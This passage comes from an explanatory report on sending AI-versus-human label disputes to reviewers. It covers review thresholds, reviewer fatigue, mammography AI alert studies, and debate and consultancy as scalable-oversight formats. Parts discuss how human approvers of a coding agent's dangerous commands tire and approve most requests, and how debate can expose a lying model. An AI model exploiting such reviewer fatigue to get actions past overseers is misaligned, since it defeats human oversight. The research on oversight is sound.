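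A model's verdict on a label can also help order the review queue. In the audit of logic formulas described earlier, the model could accept a formula, reject it and propose a correction, or mark it as unsure. Brunello and colleagues recommend that people first review outputs the software can't read, then the unsure cases, then the rejections, and the accepted formulas only if time allows. Unsure cases come before rejections because the model's proposed corrections had already repaired some of the rejected formulas. Accuracy rose fastest during the first reviews in this order.

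### How much review two similar systems needed

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review if one is better at recognising its own mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stood, and the rest went to a reviewer. There was no supervisor's label here, so the model's verdict was the only automatic choice. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

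reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability met the 76% target.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
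| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5. The formula implies that about 78% of GPT-5.4's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 84% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which verdicts were wrong.

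No clinician reviewed the referred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so the reliability figures depend on that assumption. The review percentages are also rough because models' confidence scores tend to be a few round numbers. This limits where the threshold can be set, and both systems ended up well above the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores were more informative. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different confidence scores, and all of its cases had to be reviewed.

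### Testing the threshold on trusted labels

A threshold that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. To allow for this, Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that beat each target by five points on the first half of the cases. With this margin, 95% of the thresholds met their targets on the second half, compared with 46% without it.

The labels used to set a review threshold also have to be trustworthy. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes a model that turns police crash reports into structured data. For all nine variables the study could compare, the model seemed to need more review to match the existing coded data than to match human reference labels. A developer who sets a threshold using weak labels may likewise count the model's correct objections as errors and send cases for unnecessary review.

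Conformal methods add a guarantee to this kind of test. The developer uses trusted labels to choose a cut-off that keeps the expected error rate on new cases below a set limit. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but the new cases have to come from the same source as the trusted ones. The guarantee covers the average, not any particular case. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies a conformal rule to administrative texts that AI systems read differently. It measures errors in dollars instead of counting texts, since a mistake about a large sum matters more.

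### Auditing the cases nobody disputed

Even a perfect ranking of disputes would miss the 500 shared errors in the example, which only an audit of agreed cases can find. A random sample of 200 of the 8,000 agreed cases would contain about 12 or 13 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 6%, plus or minus about three points.

The arbiter also makes mistakes. An arbiter who is right 90% of the time would catch about 11 of the wrong answers but would also reject about 19 correct ones. The audit would appear to show 30 errors, a rate of 15%, and changing every rejected label would make the sample less accurate.

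Choi and colleagues give a correction for automated judges that also works for people whose error rates are known:

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

In the example this is (0.85 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9375, the true accuracy on agreed cases. The correction gives the number of shared errors but not which labels are wrong, so the developer should get a second opinion before changing a label. The correction also fails if the arbiter shares the misconception behind the errors, because the arbiter will then accept far more than 10% of them.

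An audit can use the model's confidence to select answers for checking without assuming that the confidence is accurate. Choi and colleagues divided answers into confidence bands, sampled at random within each band, and weighted the results by band size. They tried this on GPT-5.5's answers to a broad knowledge test, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 answers checked, the accuracy estimate had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when larger bands got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. Checking mostly low-confidence answers without reweighting would under-represent confident errors.

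Guaranteeing an audit's accuracy takes more checks than getting a good estimate. By the formula Choi and colleagues use, an audit needs 738 checks to have at least a 95% probability of being within five percentage points of the truth, whatever the pattern of errors.

### Dividing the work among several arbiters

With several arbiters, the developer has to decide who reviews each case as well as which cases to review. Suppose that two arbiters have time for one dispute each, with these chances of deciding correctly:

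| | Dispute 1 | Dispute 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arbiter A | 95% | 90% |
| Arbiter B | 90% | 60% |

A is the best person for dispute 1, but giving it to A leaves dispute 2 to B, and together they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If they swap disputes, they make 1.80.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to bank fraud with a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's cases, without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The method needs only one analyst's past decision per case, which is closer to what companies have on record than every analyst's decision on every case.

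DeCCaF also accounts for some errors being worse than others. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counted about 6% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. Across several such settings, DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts were simulated, and their accuracy didn't change however long they worked.

### What is known about reviewer fatigue

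Real reviewers' accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. They selected these nine because of the decline, so the figure is weak evidence about a typical labeller.

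The number of alerts people receive may affect whether they act on them more than their workload does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million software reminders shown to 112 clinicians about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

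The study compared clinicians with different workloads and didn't test whether they were right to dismiss a reminder, so it can't show that extra reminders caused worse decisions. Still, it suggests that a system should avoid sending an arbiter the same dispute repeatedly. If 50 disputed labels result from one misconception, the system could group them and send the arbiter a single question.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that staff at one medical centre accepted alerts more readily after a redesign cut their number by 75%. Before the redesign, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant.

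Useless alerts are hard to avoid when real problems are rare. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 1% of 10,000 cases, and a model disputes 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. The model would raise 90 valid flags and 495 mistaken ones, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would uphold fewer than one in six. Valid alerts can be far rarer in security work, where one large operation linked only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

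The measurements closest to flag review come from people approving an AI agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. But Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result.

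Reviewers may also change gradually, which makes the problem easy to miss. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found signs of habituation in how often people approved AI-assisted code. The approval rate changed steadily, with no sudden shift, and the language of the reviews didn't deteriorate.

### Allowing for a tired arbiter

When an arbiter gets tired, reviewing many disputes can be worse than reviewing none. Suppose the arbiter in the main example is right on 90% of the first 500 disputes and 70% of any after that. Reviewing all 2,000 would then give 450 + 1,050 = 1,500 correct answers, fewer than the 1,580 without any reviews. Reviewing the 1,000 less certain disputes would give 1,750, only 25 more than reviewing just the best 500.

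*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that accounts for how a person's accuracy changes with workload. Each case sent to a person can make them less accurate on later ones, so FALCON counts the cases it has sent and learns by trial and error when to send another, within a set budget. In one of the paper's fatigue curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls towards 70%. On all four image datasets, FALCON did better than methods that assume constant accuracy. The people were simulated, and they didn't recover during a session.

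Mou and colleagues' system instead learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks whether recent decisions were right. With simulated reviewers based on three real image labellers, it was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a method that ignored time. Replaying the labellers' actual answers gave similar gains, though one was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern, but feedback on recent decisions helped more when a reviewer departed from it. However, the system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it refers, so if it stops referring cases to a tired person, it can't detect when that person has recovered.

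*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired while approving or blocking a coding agent's actions. It used 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. A language model and fixed rules scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to the reviewer. The reviewer was always right up to a certain number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

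| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through with full escalation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let more danger through in every case. In the earlier example, full review was worse because the arbiter was less accurate than the model on easy disputes. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, so fatigue accounts for the whole loss. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The simulation shows that the safest level of escalation can be below 100%, but 64% to 72% shouldn't be taken as a guide for a real team.

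A real team would have to measure its own arbiters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and tracking whether they disagree with the AI less often over time, which could indicate growing acquiescence rather than a better AI. It also suggests planting cases with known answers. In a queue of disputes, the team could use these to estimate an arbiter's current accuracy directly, including after a break. However, planted cases use up review time, and a few a day would take a long time to show a decline. If five of an arbiter's 100 daily reviews are planted, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% means about one extra mistake a day among them, so detecting the fall reliably would take weeks.

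## What has happened when AI disagreements were sent to human reviewers?

Breast-cancer screening provides some of the best evidence on how people handle AI disagreements, because biopsies and later scans eventually show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Several health services have tried systems in which someone re-examines a scan if radiologists pass it as normal but an AI disagrees. The radiologist's reading corresponds to the human label, and the AI's alert to the flag.

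### The German safety net

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference that includes a senior radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of what changed when radiologists at 12 sites could use an AI system called Vara MG. The study covered 461,818 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them.

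The system tags scans that look clearly normal and has a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. The radiologist reads the scan first. If the radiologist calls it normal and the AI's score is above a high threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. The radiologist, as the supervisor, therefore settles a disagreement over their own label, now knowing which area the AI marked.

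In the AI group:

- The AI rated 3,959 scans as highly suspicious. Radiologists had already found something suspicious in 1,726 of these, so no alert appeared.
- Alerts appeared on the other 2,233 scans, or 0.9% of the total.
- Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts (48%) and rejected 1,156.
- The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls, and 204 of these women had breast cancer.

The other 337 recalls were false alarms, but 38% of the recalls that began with an alert found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Recalls found cancer much less often when radiologists were concerned about a scan that the AI had tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 of these scans to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls that found 20 cancers. Automatically clearing the scans tagged as normal would have missed those 20 cancers.

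After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with the AI. This comparison is weaker evidence about flags than the 204 cancers are. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and some preferred it for scans already tagged as normal. The adjustment may not remove all of the resulting bias, and the difference also includes any effect of the normal tags. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which sells the system.

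It isn't yet clear how much the extra cancers matter. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. It also isn't known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because those women had no further tests. Eisemann and colleagues expect to answer both questions after two to three years of follow-up.

### How many flags it takes to find a cancer

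GEMINI, a Scottish study, used a lower threshold and flagged cases later. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI called Mia in the background of routine screening in Aberdeen. The radiologists saw its result only if it recommended a recall and the normal process had ended without one. Two or three arbiters then reviewed the case.

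| | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened with AI | 260,739 | 10,889 |
| Flags reviewed | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Women recalled after a flag | 541 | 55 |
| Cancers found after a flag | 204 | 11 |
| Flags reviewed per cancer found | 11 | 122 |
| Cancers found after a flag, per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 |

GEMINI needed about 11 times as many reviews per cancer and found slightly more cancers for its size. The threshold only partly explains this, because the software and populations also differed and GEMINI's AI flagged scans that at least two people had already passed. Four of its 11 cancers had also been through arbitration before the AI's opinion appeared. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold would still have found ten of the 11.

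In GEMINI, arbiters spent 30 seconds or less, about half the time an ordinary reading takes, on 63% of the flags. They usually rejected a flag because the area looked the same on the woman's earlier mammograms (54% of rejections) or had benign features (30%). The short review times make a 12% flag rate more manageable than it sounds, although nobody yet knows how many of the quick rejections were mistakes.

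A threshold that produces a manageable number of flags on past scans may not do so in live use. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women in GEMINI, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study of past scans from the same site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography AI. When researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

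### When arbiters reject correct flags

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with Google's AI and asked 22 mammography readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate as they would in their clinics. They used old scans from 45,602 women and knew which of them had developed cancer over the following 39 months, so they could check the rejected flags.

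The AI flagged many cancers that human readers had missed, but arbitration removed most of this advantage. The table shows the share of cancers found later that each pairing would have recalled. Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts.

| Cancers found later | Two humans, before | Human and AI, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
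| At the next screening | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

In all, the arbiters wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women who didn't. This is a good record if all errors count equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, so the totals alone don't show whether arbitration did more good than harm.

The arbiters had some reason to distrust the 93 correct flags. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women flagged, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only the wrong places. These women did need to come back, but an arbiter who examined the marked areas would have found no cancer there. In another 20 cases, the AI marked both the cancer and harmless areas.

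Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbiters. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. The AI couldn't use these images, so they gave the arbiters independent evidence. Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones helps people reject false alarms, but a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged. "No change" was also the main reason for rejecting flags in GEMINI, so some of those rejections may turn out to be wrong.

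Arbiters have little chance to learn from rejecting a correct flag. Test results arrive within weeks when they recall a woman, but a cancer they missed may not appear for years, and nobody may connect it with the rejected flag. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers how the AI's past recommendations turned out, but they didn't test whether this improves decisions.

Using AI as the second reader halved initial readings but increased arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the change still saves about 40% of reading time. Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that such a system may simply move work to the arbiters, who are often more senior.

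### Dividing the scans instead

A system can also draw on the different strengths of AI and clinicians without asking anyone to resolve their disagreements. Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system that chooses between an AI's reading of a medical image and the clinicians' decision. In a simulation on a large set of past British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. Unlike PRAIM's radiologists, the clinicians had no chance to reconsider when the AI disagreed with them.

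Sweden's MASAI trial tested a related idea by randomly assigning about 80,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. According to De Vries and colleagues, AI-supported screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women and reduced reading work by 44%.

*Emerging Approaches in Breast Cancer*, a review, reports a randomised trial in which outcomes for interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) were no worse with AI-supported screening than with standard double reading. This is reassuring about safety, but a clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that finding more cancers at screening helps patients.

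### What to show a human reviewer

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a similar division of work in labelling. People and an AI both judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of usable attempts that gave this verdict as its confidence.

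The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human vote was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human vote on those sentences and the AI's answer on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

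They then gave different groups of raters different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Search results and quoted evidence worked best, raising individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right without lowering it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI instead of checking it, so their accuracy rose to about 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly below that of unaided raters where it was wrong.

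Combining the AI with raters who saw only the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy. Practice probably explains part of that improvement, since combining the AI with more experienced raters who had no help gave 90.3% in a later round. By then the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A team that designs its flags for new reviewers may therefore have to change them as the reviewers improve.

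These gains have been hard to reproduce on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, which limited the possible gain.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for larger gains on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They collected ratings from 416 people and compared the majority answer of three raters with Claude Sonnet's. The majority was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. An arbiter who always picked the right side would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%.

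The researchers couldn't find a practical rule for choosing between the two answers. They tried many, mostly based on confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each setting after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

Raters were less useful as a check on the model when they saw three possible answers from it, each with a short rationale. The share of the model's errors on which the raters' majority answer was right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they also agreed with the model more often when it was right. The researchers didn't assign raters to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in separate groups of raters.

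Together, these results support PRAIM's practice of having the radiologist read the scan before any alert appears. In a labelling dispute, the arbiter could likewise examine the case and record an answer first, then see the model's evidence and, last if at all, its verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this order. None of these studies directly compared it with showing the AI's view first.

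### When the arbiters disagree with each other

PRAIM's radiologists could send a woman for a biopsy to check for cancer. Much labelling work has no such test, so the final evidence is the arbiter's opinion, which other arbiters may not share.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked annotators to find factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. GPT-5 then checked the same answers and found possible errors in 389 sections that the annotators had passed. The researchers sent these and 445 other doubtful sections to medical experts and to professional fact-checkers.

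The medical experts upheld about 90% of GPT-5's error reports. But they also found errors in 71% of the sections that GPT-5 had passed, so they may have been inclined to find fault with any section. Fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, upheld 87% of the reports and found errors in 48% of the sections that GPT-5 had passed. This wider gap suggests that GPT-5's reports helped identify where the errors were. A sample of sections known to be correct would have shown more clearly how often each group saw errors that weren't there.

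Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be about the meaning of "error", since the label covered misplaced urgency or certainty as well as false statements. More medical knowledge can't settle that kind of dispute, so someone has to decide how much overstatement counts as an error and write it down.

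### Disputes caused by unclear instructions

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreements between models to find unclear entries in a labelling guide. The guide defined 29 teaching moves that a tutor might make, and labellers had to pick one, or none, for each thing a tutor said. Six models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 utterances. The researchers scored the disagreement on each utterance with this formula:

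disagreement = −(sum over labels of p × log₂ p) / log₂ 6

Here p is the share of models that chose a label. The score is 0 if all six agree, about 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if all six choose different labels.

Two education experts then helped improve the guide in three ways, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revised text each time. The researchers tested each version by having the six models use it to label 4,032 other utterances whose labels the experts had already agreed on.

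| How the guide was revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not revised | None | 53.4% |
| Model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked the model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled 120 disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | About 300 hours, including other project work | 57.8% |

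The models' disagreements showed where the guide was unclear, but the model that rewrote it couldn't determine which reading the experts intended. Having experts check its proposals hardly helped. The experts added much more when they judged the disputed cases themselves, without seeing the models' answers, and explained their judgments. Most of the gain came on the labels that had caused the most disagreement.

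Three hours of work can't replace the six months, because the experts had already spent those months learning the material. They also did the most successful task last, after practising on the other two. The researchers didn't try 120 randomly chosen cases, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) provides more evidence that when models disagree about a case, people also find it unclear. Three models and five people classified 470 comments from scientific peer reviews. The models matched the most common human answer 95.8% of the time when they agreed with each other and 56.5% of the time when they disagreed.

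Models sometimes disagree because the instructions ask for a single answer when more than one fits. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported the rule with 93–96% accuracy on average, but they often disagreed about its main argument. A comment might argue that the rule would hurt small shops and also leave some neighbourhoods without a food store. When the researchers gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared, but the researchers argue that the list hid them without resolving them. Instructions that allowed several labels per comment would have kept both arguments in a comment like the one above.

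A flag alone doesn't show whether a dispute is about the facts or the instructions. One way to find out is to send a sample of disputes to two arbiters separately, ask each for a reason, and let them answer "the instruction doesn't cover this". If the arbiters disagree about what a scan shows, a further test or a more skilled reader may settle it. If they agree about what it shows but apply different rules, the developer should rewrite the instruction and relabel the cases it affects.

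Those cases include some that nobody disputed, because a model and its supervisor may have read the old instruction the same way and given matching labels that don't fit the new rule. If the developer instead marks one label as correct in each dispute over an unclear instruction, the model will learn from rulings that could as easily have gone the other way.

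## Can a less capable judge settle a dispute raised by a more capable model?

The radiologists who ruled on AI alerts could read the mammograms themselves, but an arbiter who knows less than the model often can't work out the answer and has to rely on models' arguments. Researchers usually call this arbiter the judge, and they have tested several formats for presenting the arguments.

Under the break-even rule, arbitration improves on silent overriding only if the judge decides more disputes correctly than the model does. Most of these experiments only compare formats with each other, so the best format can still be worse than trusting the model.

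### Three ways to present a dispute

Consultancy resembles a single flag with reasons:

1. One model, the consultant, argues for one answer.
2. The judge asks questions and the consultant replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The judge picks an answer.

Researchers usually assign the consultant an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant instead argues for the answer it would choose itself, as a model does when it flags a label.

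Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.

In a labelling dispute, one model would defend the supervisor's label and the other would attack it. Most experiments assign each model a side, so a model may have to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

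In disagreement resolution, the models may change their minds. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, describe these steps:

1. Two models answer independently, and go on only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise, step or sub-question that the disagreement depends on.
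3. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are, then keeps its own or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The exchange ends when they agree, or after five turns.
5. The judge reads the transcript and gives a final answer.

For example, two models might give a patient different risk scores because they disagree about whether one line of the notes describes a stroke. In a debate, each model would argue for its own score throughout, but in disagreement resolution, one could concede once they had found that line.

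### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to sustain

Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the question to one fact about passports, so the judge doesn't have to know everything about both places.

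The same idea works for a calculation too long for the judge to do. There are 78,498 prime numbers up to one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 79,000 and has to give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 79,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A debater who gave the true total would never have to defend a false count.

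If the claim holds, debaters trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat it as a question for experiments, since it depends on whether a dispute breaks down into pieces that the judge can check. In their small test, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing agents chose the pixels, which could be misleading but not faked, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

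### Hiding a text is different from a gap in ability

Many early experiments with language gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy in these experiments. Its own experiments used longer debates with quotations from the text, and judges did better with these than with a single consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors with the human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single consultants became more persuasive.

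When a judge can't see a text, debaters can supply the missing facts as quotations that software checks. For example, quoting the right clause can settle a dispute about what a contract says. But a less capable judge may have every fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Showing them every line of a proof doesn't help if they can't tell which line is wrong.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker AI models as judges. When only the debaters could read the relevant text, judges did better with a debate than without help, but not as well as judges who could read the text themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

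Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider that baseline weak because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant chose its own answer, judges believed the consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

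### How people judged debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each pair over three rounds. The judges were 507 people, divided among several formats.

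Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers used this choice to separate people with a true belief from people with a false one. They aimed for similar numbers of each, and randomly removed responses from a group when it was too large. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. In the main debate condition, they read a debate about those two statements and chose again.

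The balance matters because a format can mislead people as well as correct them. The experiment could hardly have shown any corrections if almost everyone had started with the right answer, and if almost everyone had started with the wrong one, even an argument that changed people's minds at random would have seemed to help.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
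| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Right answers abandoned | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence before | 57% | 58% |
| Average confidence after | 73% | 68% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differed by only nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

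The rows on corrected and abandoned answers account for the different starting points. People corrected a slightly larger share of their wrong answers with consultancy than with debate, but they abandoned right answers about four times as often. At these rates, a group that started at 50% correct would have ended at about 49% with consultancy and 62% with debate.

People who began with a false general belief gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Another group read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

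Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence. A developer could therefore accept an arbiter's confident rulings and get a second opinion on the others.

The questions required specialised knowledge but little reasoning, and no outside expert checked the statements. The results therefore don't show how well people would judge a debate about a long proof or a large program.

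### Using several judges

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also put judges into 72 groups of three in which all three had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

If each judge has a probability p of being right and their errors are unrelated, then:

probability that a majority of three is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

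In the experiments these judges came from, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 63% for a simple majority vote of three, close to what the groups achieved. Using three reviews per dispute instead of one therefore added only about four percentage points, and a fixed review budget would cover a third as many disputes.

Voting is also poor at correcting a misconception that most judges share. With weighted votes, 86% of groups in which most people began with a true general belief were right, compared with 44% of other groups. Discussion didn't improve accuracy either, which was 63.0% before people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes and 62.2% afterward.

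### When the judge is a weaker AI model

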